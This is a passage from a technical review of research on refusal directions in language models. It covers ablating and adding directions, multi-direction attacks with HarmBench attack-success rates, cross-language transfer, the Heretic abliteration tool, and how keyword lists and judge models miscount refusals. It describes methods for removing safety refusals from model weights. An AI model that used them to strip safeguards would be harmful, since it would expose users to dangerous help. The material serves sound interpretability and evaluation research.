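Ablation has the same problem because it relies on right angles. Ablating (1, 1) in A leaves an activation at (1, −1) unchanged, but ablating (3, 1) in B moves the corresponding activation from (3, −1) to (0.6, −1.8). Adding a direction, however, has the same effect in both models, because the later layers undo the stretch. Refusal and over-refusal under activation addition are therefore the safest basis for a comparison. Researchers should match the models on over-refusal, because the strengths of the added directions have no common unit. The paper used strengths of 100 for Gemma, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama.

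To compare geometry, researchers can first rescale each model's activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, both models would then give the same cosine similarity, but estimating the scale reliably takes many more than 32 prompts. Researchers can also make a cruder comparison by checking whether the same categories cluster together in each model.

Comparing behaviour also shows differences that a single refusal rate does not. A judge model classified how each steered model worded its refusals of 25 harmful prompts. With each of the seven safety directions, the most common reason was safety or ethics in all three models. With each of the other four directions, the most common response was never the same in all three. The humanising direction made Gemma cite its limits as an AI every time, whereas Llama and Qwen mostly cited safety.

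### Orthogonal directions that depend on each other

The strongest case for several dimensions comes from Wollschläger and colleagues, whose gradient search produced the concept cones mentioned earlier. A cone consists of every direction that one can make by adding some basis directions with non-negative weights:

$$\mathcal{C} = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_k b_k : \lambda_i \ge 0,\ \text{not all zero}\}.$$

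The basis directions are orthogonal to one another, yet each controls refusal. This is hard to reconcile with a single refusal coordinate, since ablating a direction orthogonal to that coordinate would leave it unchanged.

However, directions at right angles need not act independently. Suppose an early layer writes a judgement of harm to one coordinate, and a later layer reads it and writes a refusal decision to a second coordinate. The answer depends directly on only the second coordinate, but the first still affects it through the second.

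| Edit | Harm coordinate | Refusal coordinate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | Refuses |
| Ablate the harm coordinate | 0 | 0 | Answers |
| Ablate the refusal coordinate | 2 | 0 | Answers |

Each edit removes refusal on its own, and the two directions are orthogonal, but they are two steps of one mechanism. Counting the directions that remove refusal would therefore overstate the number of mechanisms.

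Wollschläger and colleagues therefore introduced a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the activations and the other direction in the layers after the edit. The pair in the table fails, because ablating the harm coordinate changes the refusal coordinate. The team reported directions that meet the condition and still control refusal, which a two-step chain can't explain. This is good evidence that a model can have more than one way to reach a refusal, but weaker evidence about how the model normally refuses, because an optimiser searched for directions with this property.

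Dependence can also run the other way. According to *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found refusal features that stay dormant until an edit suppresses earlier ones. Ablating such a feature alone would have no effect, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it is unrelated to refusal.

### Several tuned directions against one

*SOM Directions are Better than One*, from November 2025, makes a different case, based on how many refusals each method removes. A *self-organising map* fits a grid of points to data so that neighbouring points cover neighbouring regions. The researchers trained a grid of 16 points on a model's activations for 4,000 harmful prompts, then subtracted the harmless mean from each point to get 16 candidate directions. With a single point, the method would approximate ordinary difference-in-means.

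An automatic search then chose the best combination of two to seven directions to ablate. The table gives attack success on 159 HarmBench prompts. The gradient column shows results for Wollschläger and colleagues' method, with one direction ablated at a time.

| Model | One direction (difference-in-means) | One direction (gradient search) | Two map directions | Best of two to seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
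| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.1% | 32.1% | 82.4% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 81.1% | 83.0% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 74.8% | 45.9% | 75.5% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 88.1% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 93.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 78.0% | 76.1% | 89.3% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9% | 91.8% | 93.1% | 96.3% |
| Mistral 7B with an added defence | 5.0% | 1.3% | 16.4% | 25.8% |

The multi-direction method does best on every model, but the researchers tuned it much more heavily than the single-direction baseline, difference-in-means. They ran 128 or 512 trials for each number of directions, 2,304 per model in total, and scored the answers with a judge model on HarmBench validation prompts. The same judge scored the final test, and the headline figure is the highest of the six test results. For difference-in-means, they used the refusal metric to choose only the layer, so a 32-layer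 model had 32 candidates.

The researchers did not report a search with one direction. If they had put each of the 16 map directions through the same judge-scored selection, readers could tell how much of the gain came from additional directions and how much from tuning. In Gemma, tuning seems to matter a great deal, since the gradient search raised the result for one direction from 38.9% to 91.8%. Llama 2 gives better evidence for several directions, because even two searched directions reached only 7.5%. However, the difference-in-means baseline for Llama 2 is in doubt, since the team could not reproduce Arditi and colleagues' figure of 22.6%.

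The geometry isn't clear evidence for several mechanisms either. Most of the 16 directions are moderately or strongly similar to one another and to the single direction, and in Qwen 2.5 3B most similarities are close to 1. The researchers interpret this as one curved region with many facets, but a single direction with variation around it would look much the same.

The paper also reports that ablating more directions compresses the harmful activations and brings them closer to the harmless ones. In Llama 2 7B, ablating seven directions reduced the distance between the two means from 8.82 to 2.18. Compression correlated strongly with attack success in all eight models. But removing dimensions usually reduces spread whatever they represent, and each correlation uses only seven points, ordered by a steadily increasing number of ablated directions. The paper does not report testing whether a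 model keeps its other abilities after losing seven directions.

One of its side experiments tested whether SorryBench's four broad categories, such as hate speech and unqualified advice, form separate clusters in the activations. They did not. Their silhouette score was −0.17 on a scale from −1 (poor clusters) to 1 (clear ones). Clusters from a map with four points scored 0.41, though this measure favors any method that fits clusters to the data. The category directions in Gemma had similarities of 0.73–0.92. Category averages can differ reliably even if the individual prompts overlap, so a stable hate speech direction doesn't mean that the model processes hate speech separately.

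### One direction in fourteen languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, kept the kind of refusal the same and changed the language. They machine-translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Yoruba. They extracted a direction from each language with much the same procedure and numbers of prompts as Arditi and colleagues. However, they chose the refusal tokens separately for each model and language, and doubled the KL limit to 0.2.

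The test set had 572 harmful prompts per language. After the answers were translated back into English, a classifier labelled them as refusals or compliance. Even before any edit, the share of harmful prompts that the models answered varied greatly between languages.

| Harmful prompts answered | English | German | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
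| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 21.0% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

The team first ablated the English direction while models from the Yi, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families answered prompts in all fourteen languages. Compliance rose in every language, including Yoruba, where Gemma's went from 57% to 87%. They then ablated directions from German, Chinese and Thai in the three models above, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% in every language in which the models normally refuse. Adding a direction from English, German or Thai brought compliance close to zero in most languages, but Gemma still answered 28% of harmful prompts in Yoruba with the English direction added.

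The directions also had high cosine similarities across languages. This comparison is legitimate because all the vectors come from one model, but the similarity may be partly an effect of the prompts, since a translated contrast set keeps the same difference in topic in every language. The ablation and addition results are stronger evidence. So is a further test, in which the team compared harmful prompts that a model refused with harmful prompts that it answered. Because both groups were harmful, this test removes the usual difference in topic, such as weapons versus cooking. Adding the difference between the two groups made models answer between 20% and 100% of prompts that they had refused, depending on the model and language.

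"Universal" in the title means that a direction from one language works in other languages within the same model. Wang and colleagues never moved a direction from one model to another, so their results don't show that Llama's and Gemma's refusal directions are alike. The consistent pattern across models supports only the claim that the same procedure works on each of them. The pattern is also compatible with the eleven distinct directions in Gemma, because the prompts here all ask for something harmful and don't include translations of the incomplete or humanising requests.

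The restriction to safety-aligned languages, where a model refuses reliably, also matters. Directions from Yoruba transferred poorly to most other languages, though somewhat better in Gemma, which refuses more often in Yoruba than the other two models. The team attributes this to weak safety training in Yoruba. The extraction may also have contributed, since a model that answers 83% of harmful prompts leaves few refusals from which to estimate a direction.

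The separation between harmful and harmless prompts in the activations is a poor guide to how often a model refuses, even within one model. The team attributes the higher compliance in languages other than English to weaker separation, and the separation was clearest in English in all three models. But in Llama 3.1 8B, the silhouette score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), although the model answered 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

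## Keyword counts against judge models

A comparison of refusal mechanisms usually produces a refusal rate, which depends on how researchers decide which answers are refusals. In Young's study, which compares older and newer models from the same families, 74 models gave 71,926 answers to harmful prompts. Researchers can rarely read every answer, so they rely on two automatic methods. *Keyword matching* counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot". A *judge model* is a language model or classifier that labels each answer, usually after reading the request as well.

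Keyword matching takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. Unlike the refusal metric, it works on text the model has written. But it checks only for phrases that the list's author thought of and ignores the rest of the answer. A judge model can recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording, but its errors are harder to predict.

### Answers that the two methods label differently

Keyword counts and judge models mostly agree on unedited models, because a typical refusal is short and opens with a stock phrase. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 chat models on requests about protein design and compared a phrase list with a panel of three judge models on a sample of 150 prompts. The verdicts matched in 97.3% of cases, and the four disagreements were all hedged refusals that the phrase list missed. Young also cites Cui and colleagues (2025), who found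 that keyword counts for six unmodified models differed from a GPT-4 judge's results by 0.2 to 5.5 points.

Editing a model can stop it from declining requests but leave its habit of adding warnings, or remove its stock refusal phrases but leave it evasive. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared ten models with their edited versions. Keyword matching tended to overestimate refusals because it flagged standard disclaimers in otherwise harmless answers. Small judge models often underestimated refusals because they missed those that were indirect or mixed with partial help.

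*You Shouldn't Have Asked* points out that a model may announce a refusal and then do what the user asked, or agree and then not do it. Its annotators therefore labelled only whether the answer carried out the request. A keyword count and a judge model that applies this standard should disagree on such answers.

| Answer | Keyword matching | Judge that asks whether the model did the task |
|---|---|---|
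| Opens with a stock refusal phrase, then carries out the request | Refusal | Not a refusal |
| Carries out the request and ends with a warning | Refusal, if the warning contains a listed phrase and the method reads that far | Not a refusal |
| Changes the subject or recommends a professional, without a stock phrase | Not a refusal | Refusal |
| Discusses the subject but leaves out the part that matters | Depends on the wording | Depends on the judge's instructions |

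The last row is the hardest, and it can matter more than the choice between the methods. Weidener and colleagues had their judges separate full compliance, partial compliance and several kinds of refusal. On prompts about toxins and dangerous pathogens, Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the time and partially complied 2.1% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview refused 17.0% of the time and partially complied 64.3% of the time. With the same labels, the two models' refusal rates are 65 points apart if partial compliance counts as an answer and less than 3 points apart if it counts as a refusal.

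### One set of answers, three lengths

Young's 74 models consist of ten unedited models, 42 edited versions of them, and 22 further edited models that served as controls, repeat runs or outside comparisons. Each model answered the same 972 harmful prompts once, with a limit of 512 tokens per answer. Young scored the same answers with 33 refusal phrases and with WildGuard, a classifier that other researchers had trained to label refusals and harmful text. The phrases come from Heretic, an open-source tool that automatically removes refusal from models. Heretic checks only the first 100 tokens of an answer, so Young applied the list to those tokens, to the first 256 and to the full answer.

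Young expected the phrases to undercount refusals, but the data did not show this. The expectation was reasonable because Heretic selects edits that make the phrases disappear, and a model could go on refusing in other words. In one unreviewed report by a practitioner, keyword matching found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 prompts where a judge model found more than 33. The table gives the keyword rate minus the judge's rate for Young's data, in percentage points.

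| Text searched for refusal phrases | Ten unedited models | 42 edited models |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 tokens | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| First 256 tokens | +1.6 | +3.8 |
| Full answer (up to 512 tokens) | +2.6 | +8.4 |

The middle row is not quite comparable with the other two, because WildGuard also received only 256 tokens there instead of the full answer.

Keyword counts can only rise as the text gets longer, because later text can add phrases but can't remove earlier ones. For the 42 edited models, the keyword rate rises from about 32% at 100 tokens to 39.9% over the full answer. Young attributes the increase to warnings and disclaimers late in long answers that WildGuard labels as compliance. Two papers that use the same phrases and the same model can therefore report refusal rates about 8 points apart because one searches longer answers.

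At 100 tokens, the average gap of half a point is a poor reason to trust the phrases because it hides large errors in individual models. The keyword rate was higher than the judge's rate in 24 of the edited models and lower in 18, and the average absolute difference was 7.0 points. The difference was statistically significant in 25 models.

### Finished and cut-off answers

Young also separated the edited models' answers into those that ended on their own and those that reached the 512-token limit. Some of the rates below are calculated from the published gaps.

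| Answers | Refusals according to WildGuard | Keywords, first 100 tokens | Keywords, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended before the limit (20,011) | 52.4% | 42.1% | 51.2% |
| Cut off at the limit (20,813) | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.1% |

Refusals tend to be short, so they make up about half of the finished answers. Searching only the first 100 tokens for refusal phrases undercounts refusals by about 10 points. Searching the whole answer closes nearly all of that gap, but the phrase search and the judge still often label different answers as refusals.

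Most cut-off answers are long attempts to do what the user asked. Among these, the phrases flag about twice as many answers as the judge does in the first 100 tokens, presumably because many answers open with a disclaimer. Later disclaimers add another 7 points. The gap at 100 tokens is only half a point because an error of −10.4 points in finished answers nearly cancels one of +11.0 points in cut-off answers.

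The 512-token limit also affects the judge. About two thirds of the answers that WildGuard did not count as refusals were cut off, so it classified them without their endings. A model that wrote 500 tokens of background and then declined would count as compliant. With a higher limit, the phrases would have more text to match, so the 8.4-point gap would probably be larger.

### How the error can reverse a ranking

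An error in the scoring does little harm to a comparison if it is the same for every model. Let $w$ be a model's refusal rate according to the judge, $k$ its rate according to the keywords, and $g = k - w$ the gap. For two models A and B,

$$k_A - k_B = (w_A - w_B) + (g_A - g_B).$$

If two models have the same gap between their keyword and judged refusal rates, the gap cancels when the models are compared, however large it is. If the gaps differ by more than the judged rates do, and in the opposite direction, keyword counts reverse the models' ranking. You can't tell from the average gap whether this has happened.

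Suppose that 70% of model A's answers and 30% of model B's reach the token limit, because A tends to write longer answers. Suppose also that the gaps in Young's pooled answers apply to both models, which would be only roughly true of real models. With a 100-token limit, A's gap is then 0.7 × 11.0 − 0.3 × 10.4 = +4.6 points and B's is −4.0.

| | Judge | Keywords, first 100 tokens | Keywords, full answer |
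|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (talkative) | 25% | 29.6% | 37.0% |
| Model B (brief) | 30% | 26.0% | 34.5% |

A has a lower refusal rate than B under the judge model, but a higher one under keyword counting at either length. A researcher who used only keyword counts would conclude that A's refusal is harder to remove, even though the models differ mainly in how much they write.

In Young's results, switching from keyword counts to a judge model reverses the difference between two groups of edited models. For four models, Young corrected one of the editing methods to account for how these models rescale each layer's output. These four had a keyword refusal rate of 47.0%, compared with 39.9% for the 42 main edited models. With WildGuard as the judge, their rate was slightly lower, at 29.9% compared with 31.5%. The two groups contain different models, so the comparison is useful only for showing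 the effect of the scoring.

Evidence that the error depends on a model's age is weaker. Over full answers, the keywords overcounted more in newer models than in older ones when Young treated every prompt as a separate observation. The difference was no longer clear when Young treated each model as one observation, which is more appropriate for a claim about models.

Young cites *Refusal beyond a Single Direction* (Rocchetti and Ferrara, 2026), which found that keyword matching and a judge model disagreed more as interventions got stronger. If one model needs a much stronger edit than another, its keyword count is therefore likely to contain a larger error.

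Keyword errors can also affect results that a judge model scores. Heretic tries many versions of an edit and keeps those with the fewest refusal phrases, and Young's selection rule also used these counts. If a model adds disclaimers to helpful answers, the search counts the disclaimers as refusals and may select an edit that removes them over one that removes more real refusals. In Young's data, the method with the fewest refusal phrases on the selection prompts was also the best on the held-out prompts in only 7 of 12 cases.

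One of the methods, *arbitrary-rank ablation* (ARA), adjusts the weights without first estimating a refusal direction. For ARA, the keyword counts on the selection prompts and WildGuard's labels on the held-out prompts also differed on whether the newer model of a family kept more refusal than the older one, in three of the four main families. The prompts differed as well as the scoring, so this can't be attributed to the keywords alone.

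### Agreement beyond chance

Differences between two refusal rates don't show how often the methods disagree about single answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Cohen's kappa* measures agreement answer by answer and corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers that both methods label the same way. The expected agreement $p_e$ is the share that would match if each method assigned labels at random, using each label as often as it actually does. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

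Young reports 40,824 answers from the 42 edited models, of which 7,503 were flagged as refusals only by the keywords and 4,059 only by WildGuard. The numbers flagged by both and by neither can be calculated from the overall refusal rates, 39.9% by keywords and 31.5% by WildGuard.

| | WildGuard: refusal | WildGuard: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords: refusal | about 8,800 | 7,503 |
| Keywords: not a refusal | 4,059 | about 20,460 |

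The methods agree on 29,262 answers, so $p_o = 0.717$. Chance alone would give

$$p_e = 0.399 \times 0.315 + 0.601 \times 0.685 = 0.537,$$

and therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{0.717 - 0.537}{1 - 0.537} = 0.39.$$

For the ten unedited models, the methods disagreed on 808 of 9,718 answers. The same calculation from the rounded rates gives about 0.72, and Young reports 0.73. A phrase list that works well on the unedited models is therefore much less reliable on the edited ones, whose refusals researchers most need to count.

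When nearly all answers have the same label, chance agreement is high and a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. Young's eight community models, which other people had edited and published, show this effect. WildGuard classified 6.4% of their answers as refusals, and keyword matching classified 22.9%. The two methods agreed on about 79% of the answers, more than for the 42 edited models, yet kappa was only 0.18. Comparing kappas between models with very different refusal rates can therefore mislead. This effect does not explain the fall from 0.73 to 0.39, because the edited models have more balanced labels than the originals, and their raw agreement also fell, from 92% to 72%.

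### How judge models go wrong

Judge models can also fail badly, and their errors can be just as uneven. Weidener and colleagues repeated part of their test with four other system prompts. Their original panel was unavailable, so they replaced two of its three judges. One replacement, Writer's Palmyra X5, labelled 58.1% of the answers (1,335 of 2,298) as "non-responsive", a label meant for answers that are off-topic, cut off or empty. The other two judges gave this label to 17.3% and 10.5% of the same answers. But when the researchers read the answers Palmyra X5 had labelled this way, they found long technical text.

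Using three judges only partly protects against this. The panel's verdict was the label that most judges chose or, when all three chose differently, the most restrictive label, which was "non-responsive" if any judge had chosen it. So if one judge saw full compliance and another saw partial compliance, the verdict was the faulty judge's "non-responsive". The paper's original definition of refusal would have included that answer, so the researchers left "non-responsive" out of the definition for this test. In the main test, only 1.3% of answers had that label, and counting them as refusals made little difference.

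The failure affected some models more than others. A filter in Anthropic's service had blocked most of the requests that its models refused, so these answers never reached the judges. Counting the "non-responsive" labels as refusals inflated the refusal rates of other companies' models and left Anthropic's nearly unchanged. The error was easy to notice here because no plausible model gives a useless answer more than half the time. If a judge mislabelled 5% of one model's answers, the error would probably go unnoticed.

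A judge's labels can also suit some models better than others. WildGuard's labels might suit OLMo's style of refusal particularly well, because the same developer made both and the training data for both OLMo releases in Young's study include about 50,000 prompts from the dataset used to train WildGuard. Young also scored the answers with a second judge, Qwen3Guard, and the result for OLMo was similar. After direction-based edits, the newer OLMo model kept 36.9 points more refusal than the older one when WildGuard was the judge, and 32.3 points more when Qwen3Guard was. But Qwen3Guard isn't neutral for every family either, because Alibaba makes both it and the Qwen models in the study.

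Agnihotri and colleagues report that models have even more trouble judging their own answers. SmolLM2, GLM-4 and Qwen3 labelled nearly all answers to harmful prompts as refusals, including many that the team's main judge, ChatGPT-5, did not. With a judge like this, every edit would appear to fail. For answers from edited models, several judges counted too few refusals, which is especially damaging in a before-and-after comparison because it makes an edit look more effective than it was.

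Judge models may also measure different things. WildGuard's refusal label and the HarmBench classifier, which detects harmful compliance, are both commonly used to score an edit, but an answer can be neither a refusal nor harmful. Among the answers from Young's main edited models that WildGuard did not count as refusals, the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% harmful. The rest may include harmless advice, misunderstandings, and fluent but useless answers.

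In the Qwen family, this choice changed whether the results supported Young's hypothesis that refusal is harder to remove from newer models. The hypothesis failed when refusal was measured with WildGuard, because one of the four editing methods left less refusal in the newer model than in the older one. It held when Young counted every answer that the HarmBench classifier did not label harmful as safe, because all four methods then left the newer model safer than the older one.

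### Comparison with human labels

People seem to find it easy to judge whether an answer is a refusal. In the study by Agnihotri and colleagues, two annotators labelled the answers of ten models and their ten edited versions to five harmful and five harmless prompts, and they agreed on 195 of 200 answers. The correlation with these human labels was about 0.98 for ChatGPT-5, 0.79 for GLM-4 and 0.75 for keyword matching. Smaller judge models did worse, and the correlation for GPT-oss was negative.

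By this test, a strong judge model comes close to human labels, and a weaker one can be hardly better than a phrase list. The evidence is limited because the researchers correlated the number of refusals per model, so a judge that wrongly flagged one answer and missed another from the same model would still get the count right. Ten prompts are also too few to produce many of the ambiguous answers on which judges differ most.

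SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark by Xie, Qi and colleagues (2025), compared the methods with human labels answer by answer. Young cites its kappas of 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models that the researchers had trained as judges. This is the best evidence for preferring a judge to a phrase list, but WildGuard agreed only moderately with people, and Young says nobody has validated it against human labels on edited models.

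*You Shouldn't Have Asked* tested a judge model against human labels. The researchers wrote detailed coding rules and revised them over three practice rounds, after which two annotators agreed perfectly on whether each of 100 answers complied fully, partially or not at all. GPT-5.5, with a prompt based on the same rules and 25 coded examples, matched the final human labels in 95 of the 100 cases (kappa 0.857). It was less accurate on finer questions, such as whether a refusing answer had provided a real alternative, where it matched people in 83% of cases (kappa 0.605). All of these answers came from unedited models, so the judge's accuracy on the hedged, mixed answers that edits can produce is uncertain.

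Young's comparison has no human labels, so it shows that the keywords and WildGuard disagree but not which of them is right. They disagreed on 11,562 of the 40,824 answers from edited models, or 28.3%. If every answer is either a refusal or not, exactly one method is wrong on each of these answers. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 28.3%, and at least one method must be wrong on 14% of answers or more. Even if both are right wherever they agree, the true refusal rate of these models could be anywhere between about 22% and 50%.

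WildGuard is the more plausible of the two, given the results from SORRY-Bench, but disclaimers can mislead a judge model as well. When Rocchetti and Ferrara checked their judge by hand, they found that it overcounted refusals among answers with disclaimers, which is the typical error of keyword matching. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had a kappa of 0.82 on Young's edited models, but judges trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't establish that they are accurate.

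Young recommends that people label a random sample of the answers on which the methods disagree and a smaller sample of those on which they agree. A hundred disagreements for each pair of models would be enough to estimate an error rate near 10% to within about 6 points. If people sided with each method about half the time, the margin would be closer to 10 points. A study comparing two models would also need a separate sample from each, because a pooled sample gives only the average error and can't show whether the error differs between the models.

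## Checking that an edited model still works

Suppose an edited model is given 100 harmful requests. It refuses 40, complies with 35 and responds to the other 25 with gibberish. Gibberish contains no refusal phrases, so the refusal score counts it as a bypass. The measured bypass rate is therefore 60%, although the model complied with only 35% of the requests.

This error doesn't cancel out when researchers compare models, because an edit can break one model and leave another intact. For example, the same edit on a second model might produce 55 refusals, 45 compliant answers and no gibberish.

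| | Refusals | Compliant answers | Gibberish | "Bypassed" according to the refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 35 | 25 | 60% |
| Model B | 55 | 45 | 0 | 45% |

Refusal looks easier to remove from A if we compare refusal scores, but B complies more often. Excluding the gibberish gives refusal rates of 53% for A and 55% for B, so the models look alike. But this assumes that A's 25 broken answers would otherwise have split between refusal and compliance in the same proportion as its other 75. Gupta and colleagues' limit on degenerate text would exclude A altogether.

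An edited model can produce gibberish, which is the easiest damage to notice, or it can write fluently but have lost some of its ability to calculate, write code or follow instructions. A coherence check has to test for both.

### Benchmarks and cross-entropy loss

Arditi and colleagues ran one of the more thorough early checks, comparing each of their thirteen models with its edited version on six benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from 57 subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). On five of the six, the edited models lost less than one point on average, mostly within noise. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which lost 6.3 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MMLU, and Yi 34B, which lost 1.4 on MMLU and 1.3 on a test of common sense.

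All thirteen edited models scored lower on the sixth benchmark, TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The researchers point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to topics that models refuse. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, for example, the unedited Llama 3 8B rejected the premise, whereas the edited model said there was no definitive proof but then suggested reasons for a cover-up.

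The team also measured *cross-entropy loss*, which shows how well a model predicts a given text. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, it is

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The loss is zero if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability it gives the text falls. If an edit damages a model, the model's loss on ordinary text should rise.

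"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" measures loss on three kinds of text: a sample of The Pile, which is mostly web text; the answers in the Alpaca dataset; and answers each model wrote before the edit. It also tests a second edit, which subtracts the difference vector $r$ from the activations instead of ablating its direction. Subtraction removed refusals about as well as ablation, so counting refusals would not distinguish the two edits. The table gives the range of changes in loss across the thirteen models.

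| Text | After ablation | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | −0.017 to +0.027 | +0.040 to +0.338 |
| Alpaca answers | −0.023 to +0.037 | −0.052 to +0.384 |
| The model's own earlier answers | +0.003 to +0.068 | +0.102 to +0.599 |

Ablation changed the losses very little, while subtraction usually raised them much more. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the loss on the model's own answers rose from 0.118 to 0.126 after ablation and to 0.460 after subtraction. The geometric mean probability per token fell from 89% to 88% after ablation and to 63% after subtraction.

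### Why one check is not enough

Arditi and colleagues consider each of their coherence metrics flawed, which is why they used several. The flaws also differ between models.

Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, so they reveal little about the model's ability to write long text. The team also ran them without chat templates, following a public leaderboard. This is reasonable for measuring relative changes, but researchers take refusal directions from template tokens, and an edit might do more damage when those tokens are present.

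A lower TruthfulQA score can mean that the model has become less truthful or that it no longer objects to dubious questions, which is close to the purpose of the edit. If one model's safety training covered misinformation and another's did not, the first could lose more points even if the edit damaged it no more than the second.

The Pile is a poor test for models that rely heavily on their chat template. Before any edit, Gemma 7B had a loss of 5.975 on it, equivalent to an average probability of about 0.25% per token. Ablation lowered the loss slightly, but damage is hard to detect in a model that already predicts the text so badly.

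The Alpaca answers led to the most misleading comparison. In Llama 3 8B, the loss on Alpaca was 1.912 both before and after subtraction, while the loss on the model's own answers rose from 0.195 to 0.441. Subtraction did not raise the Alpaca loss in four of the five Llama models but raised it in every Qwen, Yi and Gemma model. A researcher who used only Alpaca would conclude that Llama models tolerate this edit unusually well, although the loss on the models' own answers rose in all five.

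A model's loss on text it didn't write can improve when the model changes for the worse. When the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on harmful requests and answers, its loss on Alpaca text fell from 1.912 to 1.626. They suspect this happened because the training answers, written by a Mistral model, resembled Alpaca's.

The model's own answers from before the edit are probably the best of the three texts, because they represent what the model would normally write. Even so, the loss can rise just because the edited model prefers a different but equally good wording. The loss can also understate damage. The edited model predicts each token from the original text before it, so a model that would go off course after its first mistake never has to continue from that mistake.

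### Ablation to zero and ablation to the harmless mean

Arditi and colleagues found ablation gentler than subtraction in their models, but this depends on where a model's activations normally lie. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* explains why. If a direction $r$ represents refusal, the amount of refusal in an activation $x$ seems to be

$$a = \frac{r^{\top}x}{\lVert r \rVert^2},$$

and ablation sets this number to zero. That makes sense only if zero means "no refusal", and the paper argues that there is no reason to expect this, because typical activations can be far from zero. It therefore measures the amount from a reference point, the harmless mean $\nu$:

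$$a = \frac{r^{\top}(x - \nu)}{\lVert r \rVert^2}.$$

This is an *affine* function of $x$, meaning a linear function plus a constant. In the second model of the first section's worked example, the harmful mean is (12, 1) and the harmless mean is (10, 1), so $r$ is (2, 0). The linear formula gives 6 for the harmful mean and 5 for the harmless mean, as if harmless prompts contained almost as much refusal as harmful ones. The affine formula gives 1 for the harmful mean and 0 for the harmless mean.

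The corresponding edit removes the component along $r$ and puts back the harmless mean's component:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x + \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}\nu.$$

Adding $r$ to the result moves activations to the level of harmful prompts, which should cause refusal. The table shows how each edit changes the harmless mean in the two example models, which have identical difference vectors.

| | Before the edit | Ablation | Subtraction | Affine edit |
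|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Second model | (10, 1) | (0, 1) | (8, 1) | (10, 1) |

In the first model, subtraction moves the harmless mean twice as far as ablation does, which fits Arditi and colleagues' results. In the second, ablation moves it five times as far as subtraction does. The edit that does less damage to one model may therefore do more damage to another.

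The paper tested the affine edit on ten models, and one of them, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, gave a result like the second case. This model is a recurrent network, which carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. After plain ablation, it answered a harmful request with a string of digits and word fragments, but after the affine edit it answered fluently. The researchers inspected the activations and found that ablation was a far stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

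The evidence for incoherence comes from this one model, and the researchers illustrate it with one answer and report no coherence score. They also chose the layer for their affine edit by inspecting the results, and note that a poor choice can itself produce nonsense. Refusal also doesn't end exactly at the harmless mean. In Llama 3 8B, the edit controlled refusal best when they moved activations beyond the two means by half the distance between them. Still, the example shows how a comparison could go wrong. By a phrase count, the nonsense would pass as successful removal of refusal, and a researcher who read it might conclude that refusal in recurrent networks can't be removed without destroying the model. The affine edit contradicts both conclusions.

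Another way to preserve the harmless mean is to adjust the refusal direction before ablating it. *Magnitude-preserving abliteration* (MPOA), one of the methods in Young's comparison of older and newer models, removes the part of the refusal direction that lies along the harmless mean, so ablating the rest leaves that mean unchanged. It also restores each row of the weight matrix to its original length after the edit.

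But the adjustment can discard much of the refusal direction. In the second example model, the refusal direction is almost parallel to the harmless mean, so the adjusted direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to the original. Editing the model along the adjusted direction would do little damage, but it would also remove little refusal.

### Models that normalise each layer's output

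Arditi and colleagues prove that a weight edit can replace ablation at run time, assuming that the attention and feed-forward components write directly to the residual stream. Under that assumption, the refusal direction never appears in the stream if no component can write along it.

According to Young, Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 have an extra step. They normalise each component's output $u$ and multiply every coordinate by its own learned gain before adding the result to the stream:

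$$y = \gamma \odot \frac{u}{\mathrm{rms}(u)}.$$

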